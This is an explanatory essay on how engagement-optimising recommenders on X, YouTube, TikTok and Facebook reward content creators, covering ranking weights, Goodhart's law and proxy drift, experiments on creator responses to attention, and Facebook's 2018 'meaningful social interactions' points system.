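# How Content Creators Adapt to Recommender Rewards, and What This Shows About Optimizing Learned Objectives

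## How does a recommender come to reward creators?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees on a platform. It picks the next video on YouTube, the clips on TikTok and the posts in the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter). These platforms hold far more material than anyone could look at, so the people who make it depend on the recommender for an audience. Here, a *creator* is anyone whose content a platform ranks, such as a professional video maker, a newspaper, a political party or somebody posting holiday pictures. A *user* is a person who consumes what the recommender serves, and many people are both creators and users.

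A platform can observe clicks, watch time, comments and shares, together called *engagement*, but it can't directly observe whether a user got something worthwhile from a post. Large recommenders mostly learn to predict engagement and rank posts by the prediction. This ranking rewards creators for posts with high predicted engagement, whether or not anyone intended it to. Creators adjust their work in response, and the recommender then learns from the adjusted work.

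### From a click to a ranking

X is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code. Each time the feed shows someone a post, X records what that person does, such as liking it, replying, lingering, blocking the author or scrolling on. Engineers use these records to train a model that takes a user's history and a new post and predicts the probability of each kind of action. In the version that X (2026) documented in May, the model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it outputs fifteen probabilities, including those of liking and reporting the post.

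When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a single post through the 2025 version of the code. That version collects some 1,700 posts per request, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops any that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. Each remaining post gets a score:

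score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The recommender then makes a few adjustments to the scores. By default, the 2025 code multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and a reply's score by another 0.75. The highest-scoring posts fill the feed.

The company sets the weights applied to the model's probabilities, and these weights determine which behaviour the platform rewards. Bekavac and Mayer cite an early analysis of the 2023 release, in which one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster responded to it. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X published the working weights of its newer system on 13 August 2026, and copying a link counted 40 times as much as a like. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading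 of the December 2026 code, puts a like at 0.708 points and a "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. On the December figures, a one-in-a-thousand chance of "not interested" cancels nearly four fifths of the score from a one-in-ten chance of a like.

### Exposure as pay

A score matters to a creator because it brings *exposure*, the share of user attention that the recommender gives to their content. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, write the chance that a given user sees item *i* rather than one of its rivals as

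p_i = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

where s_i is the item's score for that user, the sum runs over all competing items, and τ (the "temperature") controls how strongly the feed favours the top scorer. Near zero, the winner takes everything. At very large values the scores hardly matter. Averaging p_i over all users gives the creator's exposure.

These shares add up to one, so a creator can gain only what others lose, and if every score rises by the same amount, nobody gains. For the same reason, multiplying a creator's score does not necessarily multiply their reach by the same factor. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two or four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that their reach could grow less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet.

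Creators often earn more when more people see their work. YouTube creators, for example, earn in proportion to their views, as Hron and colleagues note. Most earn little, but a few high earners draw most of the traffic and have a strong incentive to study what attracts views. Other creators want votes or influence, and they seek exposure just as much. For example, negative political messaging in Poland increased after Facebook changed its feed in 2018.

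Creators can do all this without understanding the model. They have dashboards that show their views, their audience and where viewers came from, and they can copy successful creators and experiment. Someone who makes more of whatever did well last month is already adapting. Some people on X go further. Mick, for example, uses an AI model to go through every release of the code, then posts what has changed in terms a creator can act on.

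The platform deploys a model whose ranking rewards some kinds of content more than others, and creators make more of what it rewards. Users react to the new content, their reactions enter the logs, and engineers retrain the model on those logs and deploy it again. If creators stop changing what they make, they have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no single creator gains by changing only their own. They may never reach one, because Hron and colleagues prove that some of these games have no equilibrium in which each creator sticks to one piece of content.

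### Quality, bait and a worked example

Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, which here is value to users. It is a reasonable proxy because people tend to engage with things they like, but a creator can raise it in more than one way. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) divides a creator's effort into *quality* and *gaming*, and one post can contain a lot of both. Quality raises both engagement and value to the user, while gaming raises engagement but lowers value.

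A small example makes the consequences exact. Let q be the quality of a post and b the amount of bait in it (a misleading headline, say, or an insult that will start a quarrel), neither of them below zero. Suppose that

- engagement = q + 2b
- value to the user = q − b
- cost to the creator = (q² + b²)/2

Bait draws twice as much engagement as quality and costs the same to produce. Because cost rises with the square of the effort put into each, every further unit of effort costs more than the last, so the creator stops when the next unit would cost as much as it earns.

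If pay equals value, the creator maximizes q − b − (q² + b²)/2. Raising quality increases pay at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of q, so the creator chooses q = 1. Bait reduces pay and adds cost, so b = 0. If pay equals engagement, the creator maximizes q + 2b − (q² + b²)/2. Quality stays at 1, but bait now increases pay at a rate of 2 and cost at a rate of b, so the creator chooses b = 2.

| What the creator's pay follows | Quality | Bait | Engagement | Value to user |
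|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engagement | 1 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Engagement, when users can leave | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The creator has the same skills and costs in the first two rows. In the second row, engagement is five times higher, but users would have been better off with nothing.

The third row uses a rule from Immorlica and colleagues, in which users refuse content that has negative value for them. This caps bait at b = q. Quality rises because higher quality lets creators add more bait, but users still end up with no benefit. Being able to refuse content therefore limits the harm to users but does not restore the outcome in the first row.

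Suppose the platform's first logs came from people who posted for fun, some well and some badly, with no bait. In those logs, engagement and value are equal. An analyst would find a perfect correlation and correctly conclude that engagement is an excellent proxy at that point. But the gap between the two is 3b, and the creator chooses b. *Proxy drift* is the weakening of the link between proxy and goal as content adapts to the proxy.

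This is a case of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

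They model the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, keep only the items with the highest M, and ask whether M and G are still correlated among those items. This depends on how often the error is very large. As the selection gets stricter, the correlation fades extremely slowly if the errors are normally distributed, but it can turn negative if they follow a power law, where huge values are much more common. In such cases, by their rule of thumb, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal is safe only for picking roughly the top half of the items, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

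Those results concern selection from a fixed set of items, with errors that are unrelated to the goal in the main version of the model. A recommender would face that problem even if creators never reacted. In the worked example, the error is 3b, which creators add deliberately.

### Two different failures

People who complain that "the algorithm promotes junk" may be describing either of two failures, and the remedies are different.

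A model trained on the first logs, which contain no bait, learns that engagement equals q. It gives bait no weight because it has no evidence about it. When creators who are paid per click start adding two units of bait, the model predicts an engagement of 1 for their posts, but the logged engagement is 5. The prediction has become wrong because the content has changed. The error is visible in the data, and retraining can correct it. Given new posts with enough variation in bait, the model learns q + 2b and correctly predicts 5. Creators may then find some other feature to exploit. The field of *strategic classification*, which studies people who alter their features to get a better score from a classifier, models this cycle in detail.

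Retraining does not fix the other failure, which is that engagement is the wrong goal. The retrained model predicts engagement exactly, but the post is still worth −1 to the user. A bigger model or more of the same data will not help, because there is no prediction error left to remove and the logs don't record value to the user. In this example, retraining even makes things worse for users. The outdated model gave a baited post and an honest post of equal quality the same score, while the retrained model scores the baited post higher, 5 to 1.

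A platform can roughly distinguish prediction errors from a badly chosen goal by comparing predicted with recorded engagement on recent posts. If the predictions match the records and users are still worse off, the problem is the goal.

X is probably a current example of a recommender pursuing the wrong goal. A study of 715 American users, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, found that X's ranking favours posts that provoke anger, and that replies in particular make such posts more visible (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). Gault, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), describes the platform as driving engagement by making users fight in the replies. If infuriating posts do attract replies, a model that predicts this is correct, and the fault lies in counting those replies in a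 post's favour.

X seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Mick, the company now labels posts that push people to reply, and X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the ranking of a labelled post. Mick could not confirm that this was switched on. It is still the right kind of remedy, since it changes what earns points. But the labels come from another model, Grok, and creators can learn to write posts that it fails to label, which would repeat the first failure in the labels.

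### Why A/B tests miss the response

Platforms usually decide whether to change a ranking by running an A/B test. They split users at random, give one group the new ranking, leave the other on the old one, and compare the results. This measures users' reactions well but can completely miss creators' reactions.

Suppose the platform in the example finds a way to measure value and tests rewarding it on 5% of users. The creator makes one version of each post for everybody, so 5% of the reward now depends on value and 95% still depends on engagement. The reward for a unit of bait becomes 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.85, so the creator cuts b from 2 to 1.85. Both groups see the same post, with a value of −0.85, so the measured difference between them is zero. A full launch would have raised the post's value from −1 to 1.

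A real test would detect some effect, but only from the new ranking reordering existing posts. Creators respond very little while the test is small, and any response reaches both groups and cancels out in the comparison. Hron and colleagues point out that content often adapts only some time after deployment, so a short test can also end before creators have changed anything. Tests on stored data can't measure creators' response at all, because the posts are already fixed.

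Experiments can randomize creators instead, but creators in the two groups compete for the same viewers, so one group's gain is partly the other's loss. This violates an assumption that statisticians call SUTVA, which is that one participant's outcome does not depend on which group another participant is in. *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) finds the assumption reasonably accurate for viewers but commonly violated for producers. The two groups' items also need different rankings, yet every viewer has to get a single merged feed. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) tries to solve this problem. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) reports that one such method looked promising until a trial on a live platform revealed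 substantial interference, especially where there were feedback loops.

A more thorough design splits viewers and creators together, so that each group of viewers sees only its own group of creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. With the ranking policy unchanged, cutting the share of creators available to a group of viewers from 70% to 10% reduced view time on new and little-known content by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. To keep the loss of view time under 5%, each arm of a test would need 47% of all creators and viewers, so only one test could run at a time.

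Such designs do let creators respond. In Snap's two small isolated markets, creators received 32% and 46% less view time on this kind of content than a comparison group with a larger audience, and they submitted 2.4% and 3.6% less. But the number of submissions doesn't measure whether the posts contained more bait. The live tests in *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) have the same limitation. They also split users and creators together, and their core measure is the number of creators active each day.

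Hron and colleagues propose instead to predict the effects of a new ranking before launch by writing down what creators want, computing the equilibrium the ranking would lead to, and inspecting the resulting content. This avoids the delay and the contamination but requires strong assumptions. They assume that creators are rational, know everything about the system, and can place their content exactly where they like, and they concede that the last assumption is perhaps the least realistic.

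## Do creators change their work when attention or pay changes?

Real creators know less than the ones in Hron and colleagues' model, so researchers have to measure how much they respond to changes in attention or pay. In large experiments run by several platforms, creators who got much more attention usually made slightly more content, often by a few percent. There is less evidence on whether creators make *different* content, which matters more for users because 5% more of the same kind of posts would barely change their feeds.

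### Three ways for a feed to change

Suppose users of some platform see far more insults than they did last year. Creators may have become ruder. Rude people may have joined while polite ones gave up. Or everyone may be posting exactly as before, and the recommender now shows the rude posts to more people. The average amount of bait that users see is

B = Σ e_i × b_i

where e_i is creator *i*'s exposure, b_i is the bait in their posts, and the sum runs over everyone who posts. B can rise because the b's change, because the list of creators changes, or because the e's change.

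Suppose two creators, Ann and Bob, get equal exposure. Ann uses no bait and Bob uses two units, so B, the average bait weighted by exposure, is 1. If the recommender starts giving Bob 80% of the exposure, B rises to 1.6, although neither creator has changed anything. If exposure stays equal and Ann starts using 1.2 units of bait, B also rises to 1.6. If Ann quits instead, B rises to 2.

If a change to the recommender does damage, the platform can quickly restore the old exposure, but a creator's new habits will last until she notices that they no longer bring her attention or money. If she has left, she may never come back. Ordinary A/B tests on users mostly detect changes in exposure rather than changes in what creators make.

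In December 2022, a large Asian short-video platform hid half of all videos by small creators (those with fewer than 1,000 followers) from 4.5 million viewers and changed nothing for 9.1 million others. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) reports that the first group watched 0.33% more. The creators didn't know about the test, and both groups drew on the same stock of videos, so the difference came almost entirely from what the recommender could show, rather than from changes in creators' work. The small group of very active viewers watched slightly less, probably because they value the variety that small creators bring.

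### More attention, slightly more content

In September 2021 Twitter quietly multiplied the ranking scores of 1.6 million users' tweets by 16 for two weeks, with another 3.2 million users as a control group. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) compares the two groups' behaviour. During those two weeks, the boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, against 269 in the control group. In the two weeks afterwards, they wrote 0.66 more tweets each, an increase of 1.7% on a base of 38.3 (margin of error about 0.2% to 3.2%), and spent 1% more time on Twitter.

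The boost affected users unevenly. The median user received eight engagements in both groups, so the boost probably did little or nothing for half the people who got it, while a minority got an enormous number of extra likes. Users also differed in how they responded to engagement. Mummalaneni and colleagues used each user's history to estimate how one additional engagement would change their activity. On average, it added about 8 seconds on the platform over two weeks. The estimate was well over two minutes for the most responsive 1% and below zero for more than a quarter of users. The strongest responders tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. Some of this variation must be estimation error, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the extra like.

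The same estimates suggest that the first few likes matter most. Dividing the extra tweets by the extra engagements gives one tweet per 690 engagements, while averaging the estimates for individual users gives one per 24. Accounts that received thousands of extra likes dominate the first figure, whereas the second counts every user equally. The researchers have technical reasons to distrust the first method, but we would also expect this gap if the thousandth like had almost no effect.

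These results don't show what would happen if a platform boosted everyone, which would leave the ranking unchanged. The 1.7% is the effect of being boosted over other users, which was possible because the boosted users made up only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users. The experiment measured a change only among existing creators, not newcomers or people who had stopped tweeting, because Twitter enrolled only users who tweeted during those two weeks.

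Hu and colleagues report a second experiment, from March 2022, that comes a little closer to measuring entry. The same short-video platform raised the ranking weight of 480,048 small creators for two weeks and compared them with 480,353 others. The boosted creators got 266% more exposure and almost four times as many new followers. They uploaded 5.87% more videos and replied to comments on their own videos 37% more often.

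Only about a fifth of the accounts uploaded anything during this experiment. The 5.87% increase is an average over every account, so it could include both regular uploaders making more videos and dormant accounts starting to upload again. The published figures don't separate the two. The researchers conclude that the effect was stronger for small creators who already had some popularity. This is true of the number of videos added, but those creators uploaded more than ten times as much as the rest to begin with, and their percentage increase was smaller, roughly 3% against 6%.

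*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) cites a Facebook experiment by Eckles and colleagues in which 10% more feedback from friends produced 0.7% more new posts. The three experiments can be roughly compared if we assume that every doubling of attention changes output by the same percentage.

| Experiment | Attention, relative to control | Change in posts | Extra posts per doubling of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
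| Twitter (Mummalaneni and colleagues) | 2.7 times the engagement | +1.7% | 1.2% |
| Short videos (Hu and colleagues) | 3.7 times the exposure | +5.9% | 3.1% |
| Facebook (Eckles and colleagues) | 1.1 times the feedback | +0.7% | 5.2% |

The last column is only a guide, because the experiments measured attention in different ways and the assumption is probably not exactly right. Still, all three results are small, and a creator whose audience doubles increases their output by far less than that.

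### Going viral

Srinivasan found that people posted much more often after their first hit. He analysed over two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022 and set a low threshold for "viral" of 21 net upvotes, which is enough to beat 80% of posts. In the month after their first viral post, people posted 183% more often than in the month before, going from about one post to about three. Among some nine thousand TikTok creators, the increase was 190%, from about seven videos a month to about twenty.

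Fifty upvotes had about the same effect as five hundred, which fits the pattern in the Twitter data. Srinivasan calls this a concave "attention labor supply curve", meaning that the first units of attention prompt a lot of work and further units add very little.

The effect is 183% here and 1.7% on Twitter partly because these are different events. Someone who posts once a month may learn from a first hit that strangers enjoy what they make. The typical boosted Twitter user got no extra response, and many of those who did were already used to approval. Part of the gap may also be bias, because the hits weren't assigned at random. Someone who has just become keen on Reddit, or just got better at it, is more likely both to have a hit and to post a lot afterwards. Srinivasan compares people who had a hit with people who had written a randomly chosen ordinary post. The two groups had similar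 posting rates beforehand, and posting jumped suddenly after the hit, then faded. A slow improvement in skill would not produce that pattern, but a burst of enthusiasm might, and posting had already risen slightly in the two days before the hit. The direction of the effect is believable, but 183% is probably an upper estimate.

A hit on TikTok can lead to money and may change how the algorithm treats the creator's later videos. Reddit pays ordinary posters nothing and most of them are anonymous, so Srinivasan treats it as the better test of whether people work for attention alone.

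He also ran an experiment that avoids the selection problem. His software monitored twelve Reddit forums, picked about 2% of new posters at random, and had bot accounts leave either three or six friendly comments written by a language model. Compared with the control group, people who got three comments made about 15% more posts over the next week, but people who got six made no more.

If attention motivates people, it is odd that six comments did not increase posting. Srinivasan argues that six comments from strangers looked suspicious. Other users downvoted them more, and replies were 61% more likely to mention bots. When he split the sample by how other users received the comments, well-received comments increased posting relative to badly received ones. His explanation is plausible, but he split the sample after seeing the result, and how a comment is received depends partly on the post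 it sits under. A safer conclusion is that a little attention increased posting once, in forums he had picked partly because he expected it to work there.

The three-comment result also suggests that the comments worked through retention, a small-scale version of the entry-and-exit route. The chance that somebody posted again during the week rose by around 15%, about as much as the total number of posts. If both figures are right, the extra posts came from people who would otherwise not have posted that week, while those who would have returned anyway posted about as often as they would have without the comments.

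### Seeing fewer stars

Recommenders also control which other creators people see. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a large video platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to a tenth of its users for eight days in January 2021. In a sample of 100,000 users from the treatment and control groups, those shown fewer of the popular creators watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos of their own.

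The creators' own audiences didn't grow, so better feedback can't explain the extra videos. Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations but say they can't distinguish between them. Creators may have had more time to film because they watched less, or they may have seen ordinary videos and decided that their own were good enough to post. Everyone in the sample had uploaded something in the previous 30 days, so the extra videos came from existing creators.

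Evidence on stars who leave a platform points the other way. Hu and colleagues describe a study by Foerderer and colleagues (2023) in which a star's departure cut the remaining creators' output by 17% to 20%, mostly because they made less rather than because they left too. The two results may be compatible, because the stars in the recommender experiment stayed on the platform and kept drawing in viewers for everyone. A star who leaves may take some of that audience along.

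### Different content

The Twitter experiment didn't measure the quality of what people posted. The Reddit, TikTok and short-video studies used engagement as their measure of quality, and none found a drop. Average scores on Reddit stayed the same after a hit. Like and comment rates on the short-video platform didn't change, and likes per view on TikTok rose by about a fifth. These measures could miss a change in quality, because a creator who switched from jokes to insults could keep the same like rate.

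A second reason to expect little change in these experiments is that Twitter multiplied a boosted user's scores by 16 regardless of what they posted. This raises the reward for posting, but doesn't change the reward for an insult relative to a recipe. Similarly, in the worked example with quality and bait, if the platform doubles the reward for engagement, the creator doubles both, to 2 units of quality and 4 of bait, and the ratio between them stays the same. (The user is still worse off, since the value of the post falls from −1 to −2.) To test whether creators change the mix of work they produce, an experiment has to change the relative rewards for different kinds of work, as Facebook's 2018 feed change did for political parties in Poland.

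*Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) uses a natural experiment on YouTube. The platform allowed more advertising breaks in videos longer than ten minutes, and in November 2015 it launched a new tool for placing them. The paper treats the rule and the tool together as a sudden increase in how much advertising a creator could sell. Its data cover more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos.

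When creators could earn more per viewer, they moved into niches rather than chasing the biggest audience, and the share of mainstream content fell by about 20 percentage points. Mainstream subjects are those that a great many channels cover, and Kerkhof's examples are gaming and makeup tutorials. Her explanation is that ads put viewers off, so a makeup channel that adds ad breaks can lose viewers to many other makeup channels, while a channel on a more obscure subject has fewer rivals.

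This response is much larger than any of the changes in volume in the randomized experiments, and it came from existing creators, who changed what they made. It is also a warning to anyone designing a reward, because YouTube's rule concerned the length of videos and the number of advertisements, yet creators responded by changing their subjects. Even the direction of that change would have been hard to predict from the rule. Viewers benefit from a wider choice of topics but not from more interruptions, so it is unclear whether they gained overall.

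The cleanest evidence on whether creators change their content comes from an experiment outside the platforms. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) hired 149 freelance writers to summarize scientific papers on subjects such as cancer, sleep and vaccines, and collected 595 summaries. All the writers could earn a $5 bonus on top of their fee, typically $20, and she randomly varied what the bonus was for. Some earned it if a reader could answer questions about the research, some if a reader chose to read more, and some if a reader thought the summary would be among the most shared.

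Coders who didn't know which bonus a writer had been offered then broke each summary into statements and checked them against the source material. Summaries written to inform had about 5.5 statements, of which 4.3 accurately reported the research. Summaries had 0.6 fewer accurate statements when writers were paid for clicks, and 0.8 fewer when they were paid for shares. These writers added material that wasn't in the source, often to make the subject feel relevant. One such line began "You must have heard of rumors about vaccines causing autism". The share of summaries with exclamation marks rose from 5% to more than a quarter, and writers mentioned the study's sample less often.

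False statements did not become more common, with about 0.35 to 0.39 per summary whatever the bonus was for. The writers competed for attention by leaving things out, which is harder for a fact-checker to catch than a false statement. Those paid for shares may have drawn more unjustified conclusions, such as advice to change one's diet based on a correlation, but the evidence for this is weak.

Serra-Garcia also measured what readers learned, which bears on the earlier distinction between quality and gaming. Click rates were 24% to 25% for summaries whose writers were paid for clicks or shares, compared with 20% when writers were paid to inform. People who read only the summary answered 57% of the questions correctly when the writer had been paid to inform, and 5 to 7 percentage points fewer when the writer had been paid for clicks or shares. Those who clicked through saw the full material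 and learned much more. When readers could look back at the text while answering, knowledge across both groups was about 3 points lower if writers were paid for clicks and 6 points lower if they were paid for shares. Paying for attention thus raised the proxy, clicks, but lowered the goal, knowledge. The loss was much smaller than in the worked example because some of the extra clicks helped readers learn.

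This design isolates the first route because Serra-Garcia assigned the bonuses at random, and no audience or ranking algorithm could favour one writer over another before the summaries were finished. Its weakness is a lack of realism. The writers knew they were in a study, had the source material in front of them, and had no followers to please. Somebody posting about politics under their own name might be much less careful with the truth. However, Serra-Garcia compared her writers' headlines with real ones about the same papers in news articles, blogs and tweets, and found them similarly accurate.

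The best-known evidence on anger comes from Twitter. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) used software trained to recognize moral outrage to analyze 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People whose outraged tweets drew more likes and shares were more likely to express outrage later. Because the study followed the same people over time, the result can't be explained by angry users replacing calm ones, but a scandal could have made everybody angrier and more generous with likes at the same time. To address this, the study included two behavioural experiments with 240 participants, which supported the idea that feedback teaches people to express outrage. Together, the results are fairly convincing that likes and shares increase expressions of outrage, but small experiments can't show how much of the outrage on a real platform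 comes from likes.

### How creators find out what pays

Serra-Garcia's writers needed no feedback because she told them what she would pay for and they already had ideas about how to attract readers. Two thirds of those with public profiles advertised experience in this kind of work, and the writers' ideas did raise clicks. Platforms don't explain their rewards as plainly, so creators have to work out what is rewarded.

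Creators can use trial and error to learn which posts draw more views, but this is hard to do well. Suppose the standard deviation of a creator's views per post equals the average, which is a modest assumption when a few posts go viral and most get few views. If one style of post draws 20% more views than another, the creator would need almost 400 posts in each style to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. At three posts a month, that would take more than twenty years. A large publisher can collect that much data quickly, but most individuals can't, so they will often drop a style that works or keep one that did well by chance.

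Dashboards help only if they show the right numbers. During the Twitter experiment, users could see their likes and replies but not how many people had been shown a tweet. A boosted user whose likes tripled had no way of knowing that Twitter was showing their tweets to more people. If they had been posting about their cat that fortnight, they would naturally have concluded that people liked the cat posts. With a view count next to the likes, they could at least have seen that each viewer was no more enthusiastic than before.

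Copying others gets around the shortage of data, since a creator can look at thousands of other people's posts. But successful posts are easier to find than the many that used the same trick and failed. If every hit opens with a shocked face, that may be because nearly every video does. Brady and colleagues found something close to imitation in the Twitter data, where users adjusted their outrage to what was normal in their network. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, people responded less to the likes they got themselves, since they could see what was normal without having to learn it from feedback. A habit can also outlast the reward that started it, because newcomers learn it from other users and not from the ranking.

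Creators also act on theories about the algorithm, which may be wrong. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes channels that made their videos longer because they believed YouTube favoured watch time. An executive at one video network put the ideal length at 10 to 16 minutes. YouTube also allowed more advertising breaks once a video reached 10 minutes. A creator who moved from eight minutes to eleven and earned more might credit the algorithm when the money came from the advertisements.

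Creators don't always plan to do what they think the algorithm rewards. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators how they would handle a hateful comment. The creators thought that replying would help their visibility more than deleting or ignoring the comment. They may well have been right about X, whose 2023 code heavily weighted replies that the original poster answered. But this belief did not predict what they said they would do. They tended to choose the response they expected to protect them emotionally and look good to their audience. The survey covers only intentions in an imagined, unpleasant situation, where visibility probably matters least to creators. Beliefs about the algorithm may well determine decisions such as video length, which are much less unpleasant than arguing with someone who hates them.

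## What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed what they rewarded?

Facebook in 2018 and YouTube in 2012 each changed the relative rewards for different kinds of content, which the boosts in the Twitter experiment did not do. Many creators said they changed their work in response. But both companies changed the rewards for everyone, so no control group of creators stayed under the old rules. The evidence is mostly company statements, leaked memos and before-and-after counts.

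### Facebook's points

Creators were gaming Facebook's feed well before 2018. *Cleaning Up News Feed Spam* (Facebook, 2014) describes posts that openly asked readers for likes, comments or shares. In surveys, users rated these posts 15% less relevant than other posts with similar engagement. This result directly measures proxy drift, because the same engagement was a weaker sign of relevance when creators had asked for it. In December 2017, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced that the company would demote such posts, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!", using a model trained on hundreds of thousands of posts that staff had categorized.

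A much bigger change followed a month later, when Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. He warned in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that publishers and businesses would lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts. Fortune (2018) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of "relevant content". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He argued that passively watching videos is worse for people than interacting with each other, so he was trying to correct a badly chosen goal rather than a prediction error.

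The company also had a less public motive. In 2021 two Wall Street Journal reporters, Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described internal documents in which staff worried that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. The staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. To measure "meaningful" interaction, the company used a points system:

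| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose a local newspaper posts photographs of a new playground and, the next day, an article headlined "Who let these people ruin our park?" Ignoring the multipliers, the two posts might score as follows.

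| | Playground photographs | Angry headline |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 200 (200 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 20 "love" (100 points) | 60 "angry" (300 points) |
| Significant comments | 4 (120 points) | 40 (1,200 points) |
| Reshares without text | 2 (10 points) | 0 |
| Significant reshares | 0 | 10 (300 points) |
| **Total** | **226 actions, 430 points** | **150 actions, 1,840 points** |

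The angry headline gets a third fewer responses but more than four times the points. Most of its points come from comments, which count the same whether friendly or furious. If 30 of the 40 commenters were telling the newspaper to stop publishing this sort of thing, their comments would still earn it 900 points.

### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about nearly the same problem. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, a text comment earned between 15 and 30 points depending on its length. At the minimum of 15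 points per comment, and 5 per share, the post would have earned 305,000 points. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care did much worse, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a self-interested reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% from the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018. Some other publishers lost far more, including Breitbart, which lost 46%.

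Political parties also told Facebook that its new algorithm had changed what they posted. In an internal report from April 2019, two of the company's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. The team explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to make them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

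Facebook's rules against engagement bait did little to prevent this, because they targeted posts that asked people to respond, and a party can start an angry argument without asking anyone to comment.

### What Facebook found and what it fixed

The change achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found content from close connections more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse. This looks like the wrong-goal failure again, since the points went up even though at least some users liked their feeds less.

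The data scientists thought reshares were a large part of the problem, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them. The algorithm had a term called "downstream MSI" (for "meaningful social interactions"), which raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that weakening this term reduced the spread of false content. In the spring of 2020, Facebook removed it for civic and health content.

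Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the fix to other content. According to her memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This is a poor test for a change of goal because it would rule out changes that help users but cut engagement, such as rewarding creators for value in the worked example with quality and bait.

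Facebook also took years to change how much emoji reactions counted. In late 2017, according to a news report reproduced by the Brazilian outlet Canal Meio, an employee asked whether giving them five times the weight of a like would favour "controversial" posts over "agreeable" ones. By July 2020, researchers had found that the more "haha" reactions a civic post got, the less its viewers considered it trustworthy or good for their community. That September the company set the weight of "angry" to zero, of "love" and "care" to 2, and of "wow", "sad" and "haha" to 1, so "haha" still counted in a post's favour. Afterwards users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that their level of activity did not change.

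People have probably blamed the angry face too much. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. In the playground example, if everything else stays the same, the new weights reduce the angry headline to 1,540 points and the photographs to 370. The headline still scores about four times as high because of its comments and reshares.

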